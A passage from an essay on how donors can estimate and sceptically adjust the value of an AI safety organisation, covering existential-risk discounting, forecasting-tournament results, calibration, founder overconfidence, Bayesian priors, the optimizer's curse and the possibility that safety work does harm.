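If the danger never passed, the answer would be 0.1. So the hypothesis can multiply the value of the work by more than a thousand, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Precautions are well worth taking if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

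Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high usually attribute it to new technology, and more new technology will come. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model the risk comes from consumption rather than technology, and that societies are assumed to spend their money optimally.

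He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, because answering it would take too long. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. For an AI safety organisation, this argument matters most, because if AI either kills everyone or makes later extinction very unlikely, surviving its arrival could be worth nearly the whole future. A founder who relies on this argument should say so, because it adds a second large claim about AI to the claim that AI is dangerous.

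The expected number of lives saved can be very large even if the danger is unlikely to pass. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these make the work 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but an estimate that started with 10⁵² future people would still include 10⁵⁰.

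The same thing happens with smaller numbers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is five centuries in the first case and a thousand in the second, or about 105 on average. With 10 billion lives per century, averting one microdoom saves about a million lives in expectation, 21 times as many as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. About 96% of that value comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

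This answers Thorstad well as far as averages go. Ord had already conceded that a high continuing risk would reduce the value of the work from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", and Thorstad's calculations are correct for a world where the risk stays high. But an average that comes almost entirely from one unlikely case is only as reliable as the estimate of that case's probability. One reader told Bentham's Bulldog that the argument now also has to assume that technology can remove nearly all other risks, and that this would make it less attractive to many donors. Ord suggested that a better criticism might accept the averages and question whether people should act on them, which is a separate problem.

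### How to report the result

The founder should give the change in probability first, with the starting risk and the date, and then the number of lives under each population, stated separately. For the founder's own belief, that means a fall of 160 microdooms in the risk of catastrophe by 2100, from a starting risk of 20%, for $10 million:

| Who counts | Lives per microdoom | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
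|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,300 | 1.3 million | $7.50 |
| The same, plus 20 to 30 billion people born later | 28,000 to 38,000 | 4.5 to 6.1 million | $1.60 to $2.20 |
| 10 billion people per century, with a 20% risk in every century | 50,000 | 8 million | $1.25 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 1 million | 170 million | $0.06 |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, with survival guaranteed after this century | 10 billion | 1.6 trillion | less than a thousandth of a cent |

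A donor who rejects one of these populations can use another row or a different number without redoing the estimate of what ten people can achieve.

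## Testing whether the estimator's probabilities can be trusted

Every row of that table depends on the founder's beliefs that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and that ten people can multiply the odds of survival by 1.001. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by comparing thousands of predictions with the weather, but nobody can check the founder's that way, because the founder has made only one prediction about the end of the world.

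A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event an 80% chance was off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, and averaging the squares of those errors gives a score of 0.16. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 100% would have scored 0.20. Someone who believes 80% therefore does best by saying 80%, which is why people who run forecasting contests like such rules. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little about which events will happen, while someone who could pick out the eight in advance would score 0.

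### When the probabilities are tiny

Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 independent events a chance of 1 in 1,000 each, and none of them happens. If the forecaster is right, this result had a 37% probability (0.999^1,000). If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 each, it had a 90% probability. The result therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and it would take about 3,300 events with none happening to favour it by 20 to 1. Brier scores don't help, because both forecasts score close to zero when an event doesn't happen (a millionth for 1 in 1,000 and a hundred-millionth for 1 in 10,000).

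Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. The founder's own effect is even harder to observe, because people will see the world either with the organisation or without it, never both. Under the founder's theory, humanity had an 80.016% chance of reaching 2100, compared with 80% if the organisation achieved nothing. Survival to 2100 would therefore favour the founder's theory by a factor of 1.0002.

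A county could test the village lifeguard's effect, a fall in the chance of a drowning from 5% to 2%, in one summer by comparing about 600 lakes that have lifeguards with 600 that don't. Testing the founder's 160 microdooms to the same statistical standard would take about 100 million Earths with the organisation and 100 million without it.

### The 2022 tournament

There is more evidence about the baseline risk, although it consists of informed people's beliefs. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its main results. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, whose earlier predictions about politics and economics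 had been unusually accurate.

Participants first gave their forecasts privately. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said. The organisers paid for explanations that teammates found useful, and spent about six months writing definitions so that people would be disagreeing about the same thing. They defined "extinction", for example, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. This definition is close to the founder's idea of a catastrophe.

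These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The 3% is the median of the AI specialists, not of all 80 experts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, highlights that the two groups agreed on the risk from natural causes. They probably agreed because geological records give a base rate. The experts therefore can't simply have been gloomier about everything. But people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics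 and nuclear war, so general views about how fragile the world is probably affect the AI figure too.

Four months of argument hardly brought the groups' estimates closer together. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger put little weight on this convergence, since news during those months could have had the same effect.

Who took part also matters. Readers commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The bias could also run the other way. Karger suspected that the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts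 were wrong and the exercise wouldn't be enjoyable. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups' forecasts.

Groups chosen in other ways give a wider range of estimates. The Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In March 2026, 89 people at Harvard answered questions before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% afterwards, but the question assumed that nobody would impede AI development, and people who go to such an event are not typical.

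In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of researchers, asking 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a middling figure: the median researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This covers more than the founder's catastrophe, because people who have lost control of their future may still be alive. In addition, most of these researchers study how to build AI rather than what it might do to humanity.

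The founder's factor of 1.001, with each of these risks as the baseline, gives:

| Baseline risk | Who gave it | Fall in risk | Cost per present-day life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the 22-person debate | 1.2 microdooms | $1,000 |
| 0.38% | Tournament superforecasters | 3.8 microdooms | $320 |
| 3% | Tournament AI experts | 29 microdooms | $41 |
| 5% | Surveyed AI researchers | 47 microdooms | $25 |
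| 20% | The founder, and the worried side of the debate | 160 microdooms | $7.50 |

Karger advised anyone using the tournament's figures to try both groups' numbers and see whether the decision changes. Here the decision is the same with either group's baseline, as long as 1.001 is right, because even at $1,000 per life the organisation would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. None of these forecasters commented on the 1.001 figure.

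### What the short-run questions revealed

The tournament also included questions that would be answered early, partly in the hope of learning whose long-range forecasts to trust. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

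Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, which is a good reason to ask several people instead of one.

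Participants who had done well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had done badly, so a donor can't use results on the 38 questions to decide whose view of AI risk to adopt. The superforecasters' poor predictions about AI weaken the case for preferring their 0.38% estimate, since that case depended on their record. But they don't show that the experts' 3% is right, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will win a mathematics medal can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

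More outcomes will be known in 2030, but they won't settle this either. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists two forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI by that date: one in a million from the superforecasters and 200 in a million from the AI experts. If humanity survives until then, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0002, as little as survival to 2100 would favour the founder.

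The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

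Converting these forecasts into extinction forecasts takes a further guess. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' probability of extinction was a quarter of their probability that a tenth of humanity would die, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. Applying the same ratios to the panel's forecasts gives an extinction risk of roughly 0.4% to 0.5% after slow progress and 2% to 2.5% after rapid progress. So a good part of the disagreement about the baseline could be disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and new evidence about that comes in every month.

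### One in how many?

All of these figures came from people answering in percentages. As part of the 2022 project, the Institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to the same people with a different form of the question. They showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance":

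| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for 1 in X, beside examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a baseline of 2%, the founder's factor of 1.001 implies a cost of about $61 per present-day life saved. With a baseline of 1 in 30 million, it implies about 0.3 lives saved in total, at $36 million each. This disagreement about the baseline is far larger than any other, even though the same people gave both numbers.

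The researchers changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it, so there are at least two possible explanations. The list included several very rare events, which may have led people to give very small numbers. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought this could mean either that people are badly calibrated or that they were only trying to say the risk is very low. The percentages may instead be the misleading answers, because most people rarely use a percentage below 1, so "2%" can be an ordinary way of saying "very unlikely".

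One reader of the tournament report pointed out that 0.1% feels low while "1 in a thousand" feels high. People expressing the same mild worry would therefore give a much smaller number when writing "1 in X" than when writing a percentage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) similarly notes that people generally find a 5% chance less risky than a 1 in 20 chance.

When Karger described the test, the Institute hadn't given it to experts or superforecasters. An employee, speaking personally, expected the new form to affect them less, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the matter replied that the effect could be much smaller than a factor of 600,000 and still be large. Even a thousandfold drop in the superforecasters' answers would change any calculation that used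 them.

AI researchers are subject to such effects too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every event in the survey. In Grace's later survey, researchers gave a median chance of 5% to extinction or loss of power caused by AI, but a separate group gave 10% when asked only about cases that result from people failing to control AI. Those cases are only part of the broader outcome, so they can't be more likely than it is.

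Familiar examples can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked the host to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed below 1 in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000. Karger didn't yet know whether examples help on average.

A factor of 1.001 is even less familiar than a percentage or a 1-in-X chance, and hardly anyone has a feeling for the difference between 1.001 and 1.00001. With a baseline risk of 20%, the founder's claim amounts to a 1 in 6,250 chance that the organisation makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, so it is better to express each chance per million: 160 for the organisation,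 20 for bee and wasp stings, and about 3 for lightning. The founder can then consider whether ten people with a testing tool are really about 50 times as likely to save the world as an American is to die from lightning. The founder may believe that they are. But a founder who hesitates and offers 5 in a million instead has cut the estimate by a factor of 32 without learning anything new about AI.

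### What founders think of their chances

The founder also has an interest in the answer. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most of them by starting the business themselves. Asked for the odds that their business would succeed, 81% gave at least 7 out of 10, and 33% gave 10 out of 10. The average was 8.1.

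The earlier studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed gave much less reason for confidence, because between 50% and 71% of the businesses in them had closed or changed hands after about five years. If half of businesses succeed and every owner predicts an 81% chance of success, the average Brier score is 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the owners. Each could decide what "succeeding" meant, the survey didn't specify a deadline, and a thriving shop sold after three years counts as a discontinued business in these statistics. A second question, about the odds for any business like theirs, avoids most of these problems. The average answer was only 5.9, and 68% of the owners rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, while 5% rated them below. Some of the 68% were surely right, but a large and fairly representative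 group of owners can't on average have chances that much better than those of similar businesses.

Owners with little preparation were also as confident as the rest. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors, including education, experience and starting capital, that earlier research had linked to success or that they expected to matter. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the owners' answers, so an investor could learn almost nothing about a business from its owner's confidence.

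The second question also works for the founder of an AI safety organisation, even though shopkeepers in 1985 differ from AI safety researchers and a founder who says 10% is not claiming certainty. Suppose the founder gives this team a 10% chance of getting the leading AI companies to adopt its test for hidden abilities, but gives any similar team 3%. The founder should explain the difference to donors, for example by pointing to a signed agreement with one of the companies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that owners talk to board members or advisers who are somewhat detached from the business, and a donor can ask such people for their own estimate.

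### What the founder can put to the test

Forecasts of dated milestones are the easiest to check. The founder could write down 20 forecasts for the organisation's first two years, for example that the test will find an ability that engineers have deliberately hidden in a model, or that one leading AI company will have run it by a given date. Suppose the founder gives each forecast a 70% chance and only ten come true. A well-calibrated founder would have less than a 5% chance of getting ten or fewer right. The result is also nearly six times as likely if the true rate is 50% as it is if the true rate is 70%. Checking 20 forecasts of ordinary events can therefore be more informative than checking 1,000 forecasts of very rare ones.

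That assumes the milestones are independent, which is seldom true within one small organisation. If the chief engineer leaves, ten of them may slip at once. It helps to include forecasts about other people's work, and to avoid any whose outcome the founder can arrange. ControlAI could set dates for its milestones in the same way, such as for superintelligence becoming a top-ten political issue.

Events can quickly overtake forecasts about AI in general. In April and May 2026, panel members for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which tests AI systems, had measured 3 hours and 6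 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A founder whose plan gives AI companies five years to adopt a test should consider what happens if the dangerous systems arrive in two years.

A donor can also give the milestones to outside forecasters, who don't depend on the organisation for a salary. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu) describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so people who have forecast well tend to keep doing so. The donor should withhold the founder's own numbers until the forecasters have answered, then take the median of their answers. Forecasters with good records are most useful for questions like whether a particular company will adopt a particular test by 2031. The tournament gives little reason to think they can also judge how adoption would affect the risk of extinction.

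For questions that will never have an answer, researchers have tried paying people to predict what a group of good forecasters will say. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger's team compared this with paying for accuracy and with paying nothing, using short-run questions so they could check the results. Both kinds of payment improved the forecasts by about the same amount. The tournament also used the method, for its long-run questions, and the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But if the whole group is wrong about extinction, the method rewards people for predicting its mistaken forecast.

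The easiest test is to ask the founder again. In the same spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question for a second time, nine months after the first. It asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level, which is the difference between electricity and agriculture.

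Some of those people had presumably learned something in nine months, so a changed answer isn't always an error. For the founder, a shorter gap would be better, with the question put in a different form each time and the earlier answers out of sight. The founder could estimate an odds factor in January, a number of chances in a million in February, and in March the number of equally good organisations needed to halve the risk. If the factor is 1.001, the baseline risk is 20% and the organisations' effects multiply, the March answer should be about 810. An answer of 50 would imply a factor of about 1.016, and 100,000 would imply about 1.000008.

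If the three answers are far apart, the founder doesn't yet have a stable belief to put into the formula and should report the whole range. If they agree, the founder is consistent but may still be wrong.

The most informative result would be whether the companies adopt the test. The founder gave that a 10% chance, which is already included in the estimate of 160 microdooms. The estimate rises to 1,600 microdooms if they adopt it and falls to about zero if they clearly refuse, unless the organisation has another way to reduce the risk. Neither result would show whether the test would have caught the systems that matter. Engineers can hide abilities in a hundred models and count how many the test finds, and a donor should want to see that number. But they can only hide abilities they have thought of, in models they are able to build, while the founder's estimate depends on the test finding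 abilities that nobody put there on purpose.

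## Correcting for optimism, selection and possible harm

Suppose the founder passes these tests, still puts the cost at $7.50 per life, and is as likely to guess too low as too high. A donor should still expect the true cost to be higher than $7.50, for much the same reason that a diner should be wary of a restaurant with a perfect score from three reviewers.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky compares two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 averaging 4.75 and is clearly the better bet. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with the problem of small review counts by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

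Karnofsky criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and took the product as the expected value of a gift. He argued that they should combine the product with a prior, meaning what they would have expected from such a project before seeing the estimate. If most projects need thousands of dollars to save a life, most of those that appear to do it for $7.50 are ordinary projects whose estimates contain a large error in their favour.

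### Pulling the estimate towards a prior

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Assume that the true values of projects follow a bell curve with middle *m* and standard deviation *p*, and that an estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation *e*. Then

adjusted estimate = (m/p² + x/e²) / (1/p² + 1/e²).

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, weighted by how precise each is. If the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 is adjusted to 5. With a standard error of 10, it is adjusted to about 0.1. With the same prior, any estimate *X* whose standard error is also *X* is adjusted to X/(X² + 1). Once *X* is above 1, a larger estimate with a proportionally larger error therefore gives a smaller adjusted estimate.

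Costs per life vary by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. We can assume a prior centred on one life per $5,000 with a spread of one order of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of projects save a life for between $500 and $50,000. This prior is generous because it makes the typical project about as good as GiveWell's top charities. We can also assume that the founder's estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude, which means about a third of such estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100.

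The base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is 3.70, and that of 7.5 is 0.88. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of a quarter, which gives

(3.70 + 0.88/4) / 1.25 = 3.13,

or about $1,400 per life. At that price, $10 million saves about 7,300 people instead of 1.3 million.

The $1,400 cost per life is a median, but expected lives saved depends on the mean number of lives saved per dollar. The adjusted belief still has a spread of 0.89 orders of magnitude, so a small chance of a very low cost per life raises that mean well above the median. For this kind of distribution, the mean is e^((2.303 × 0.89)²/2) times the median, or about 8.3 times. This gives about 61,000 expected lives saved, at $160 each. Half of that total comes from a 2% chance that the true cost is below $20 per life.

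The prior's mean and median also differ. If the median project saves a life for $5,000 and the spread is one order of magnitude, the average project saves one for about $350. For the average project to save a life for $5,000, the median would have to be about $71,000, and the founder's organisation would then come out at $1,400 per life by the mean. A donor who gives a prior of $5,000 without specifying mean or median therefore leaves the organisation's estimated cost per life uncertain by a factor of eight.

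The choice of spreads matters even more:

| Spread of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Error of the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Median cost per life | Cost per life by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $3,400 | $1,800 |
| 1 | 1 | $190 | $51 |
| 1 | 2 | $1,400 | $160 |
| 1 | 3 | $2,600 | $240 |
| 2 | 2 | $190 | $0.96 |

The last row is absurd, because a sceptical adjustment should not produce a lower cost per life than the founder's own $7.50. Half of the mean number of lives saved comes from a roughly 1 in 1,800 chance that the $10 million saves more than 2 billion people. Nobody who chose a spread of two orders of magnitude would have had that in mind, so anyone who uses the mean should first check how much of it comes from the far end of the distribution.

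### The prior is a guess as well

BeerAdvocate could look up the average rating of its beers, but Karnofsky admitted that charities have no such average and that people disagree about which group to average over. For a deworming charity, the group could be other deworming charities, all health charities, or all attempts to do good. For the founder's organisation, it could be AI safety groups, new charities or research start-ups. Nobody has measured the lives saved per dollar in any of those groups.

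BeerAdvocate also gave no reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed the site had once added more, and that when it lowered the number, little-known beers with a few high ratings overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

A reader, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness affects the estimate for a typical charity. He took an estimate of $100 per life for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, as he thought GiveWell believed, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one order of magnitude, as he thought the rival group Giving What We Can believed, the figure is about $260. He suspected that the two groups' real disagreement was about this spread.

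Karnofsky concluded that people can seldom make the adjustment well with an explicit formula. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it, though he conceded that a gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He was equally critical of people who said that having no strong prior allowed them to take a rough estimate more or less literally. Taking the $7.50 estimate literally implies a prior so wide that saving a life for a tenth of a cent would be no surprise, and hardly anyone believes that.

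He also distrusted round-number discounts. A founder who cuts the estimated lives saved per dollar by 90% "to be conservative" gets $75 per life, but the adjustment to $1,400 was a cut of more than 99%. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can took a published cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life from deworming, assumed that the charity wasted about a quarter of its money, and concluded that the resulting $4.60 was still excellent. His discount allowed for waste but not for mistakes in the $3.40 figure. GiveWell's follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

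More evidence makes the prior matter less. If four people independently estimated the founder's cost at $7.50, each with an error of two orders of magnitude, their average would have an error of one order, and the adjusted median would fall from $1,400 to $190. But if all four relied on the same guess about what the AI safety field can achieve, their estimates would be closer to one estimate than to four independent ones.

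### Choosing the best of many

Donors usually hear about the founder's organisation because somebody picked it out, and this selection can also inflate the estimate. The charity with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high, just as the builder who bids lowest for a contract is often the one who most underestimated the cost. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased on its own.

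Suppose three options are equally good, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. If the options really differ, the overestimate is smaller, because the best one needs less luck to come first. It averages 0.54 when neighbouring options are one unit apart, according to the correction published by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their first version gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. At that distance, the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

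With errors as large as the founder's, the effect is enormous. Imagine a donor comparing organisations that all save lives at exactly $5,000 each, so there is nothing to choose between them. Typically, the best-looking one would appear to save lives at these prices:

| Organisations compared | Errors of one order of magnitude | Errors of two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
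| 3 | $710 | $100 |
| 10 | $140 | $4 |
| 30 | $45 | $0.41 |

When ten organisations are compared using estimates with errors of two orders of magnitude, the one with the best estimate looks better than the founder's $7.50 per life saved, even though it is no better than a malaria charity. The donor may not know how many organisations were compared. Founders also discard project ideas, and if this founder sketched ten and kept the one with the highest estimate, the same selection had already inflated that estimate before any donor saw it.

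*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, argues that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may have chosen as well as anyone could and only expect too much from it. That holds when the estimates are about equally reliable. If reliability varies enough, picking the highest estimate can predictably select the wrong option, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*. The commenter worried about comparisons between AI safety research and cash payments to poor families, because people know far more about the cash payments.

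*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulated a donor choosing among 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects all came from the same bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Fifteen charities had well-grounded estimates with an error of 50 lives, and the other fifteen had speculative estimates with an error of 200. Over 10,000 runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and chose the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

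Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is the same weighted average that Karnofsky used. In titotal's simulation, this average multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good as a grounded one to rank equally. With this correction, the simulated donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

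How much to believe a high estimate depends on the ratio of the error to the true spread, which gives supporters of AI safety work a fair reply. In titotal's simulation, AI safety projects and health charities had the same spread. If AI safety projects really do vary more, with a few enormously valuable ones among many that achieve nothing, a high estimate deserves more belief than it would in the simulation. Supporters would have to show that the projects vary that much, and a wide range of estimates doesn't show it, because errors alone could produce the same range.

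### Can anyone make the correction?

In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, was hopeful that the curse could be remedied. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith doubted that the remedy was realistic. In a later discussion, Smith accepted that people can use priors but maintained that it is often "very hard to defend any particular prior".

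The simulation worked because titotal had chosen the spreads of both the true effects and the errors, and so knew them. A real donor sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. To separate the two, the donor would need a record of what similar projects achieved, and where such records exist, the uncertainty is usually modest already. The curse is also worse when the errors are long-tailed and milder when the true effects are.

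Errors shared by all the groups make the optimiser's curse weaker than a formula for independent errors would suggest. For example, if every AI safety group uses a baseline risk of 20% and the true figure is 2%, all their estimates are far too high, but no group gains an advantage over the others. A donor can ignore this error when choosing among the groups, but not when comparing them with bed nets, because it doesn't affect the bed net estimates.

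GiveWell decided against correcting its final figures for the optimiser's curse. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell mostly deals with the problem by adjusting the inputs sceptically, though not always consistently. For example, the case for deworming rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment that found surprisingly large gains in income, so GiveWell multiplies the benefit by 0.13. titotal thought that adding a general correction would partly count the same doubt twice, but also wondered whether GiveWell was overlooking the effect of its own selection of programmes, since two programmes can receive equal scrutiny and still end up with very different amounts of uncertainty.

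The founder can partly apply GiveWell's method. The founder gave this team a 10% chance of getting its test adopted but gave similar teams only 3%. Using 3% for this team too cuts the estimate from 160 microdooms to 48 and raises the cost to $25 per life. There is no comparable figure for how much adoption would lower the risk, so that input still needs a prior.

Smith is right that nobody can defend a corrected estimate of $1,400 over one of $200 or $3,000. But the sceptics haven't given a reason to go back to the original $7.50. The direction of the correction is much better supported than its size. A donor who refuses to choose a prior can still work out how wide the prior would have to be for the organisation to beat the alternatives.

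### Work that makes things worse

A calculation in powers of ten also can't represent harm, because a power of ten can be very small but never negative. Toby Ord noted in a 2011 reply to Karnofsky that the cost-effectiveness of health projects can't strictly follow a distribution that allows only positive values, because some projects do harm.

In AI safety, some people consider harm the main uncertainty. In an April 2026 comment on Hazem's estimate of the value of a safety career, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that all of the difficulty lay in "having the sign of your impact be positive". He thought it would be very hard to have no effect at all. In his view, even nonsense does harm because it takes attention away from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

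Michael Dickens, another commenter, called the possibility of harm the biggest thing missing from Hazem's model. He believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that more theoretical work would have been better. He also worried, with less confidence, that research on today's models crowds out work on the far more capable systems to come. Dickens didn't name particular research or say how much faster AI had arrived because of it, so his comment supports including harm in the calculation but doesn't help estimate its size.

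The founder's test for hidden abilities could do harm in several ways. A company might release a dangerous system because it had passed. Engineers might use the test to find commercially useful abilities they would otherwise have missed, which would speed up development. Regulators might settle on this test and stop looking for a better one.

Hazem hadn't considered harm before and suggested a simple way to model it: a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The average is an 8% reduction per doubling. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to an existing model that already allowed for harm. This was a calculator from Rethink Priorities that compares health, animal welfare and extinction projects. Putera quoted its default settings for a small AI project:

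- a 96.4% chance of no effect
- if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad
- a 30% rise in the probability of extinction if it is bad

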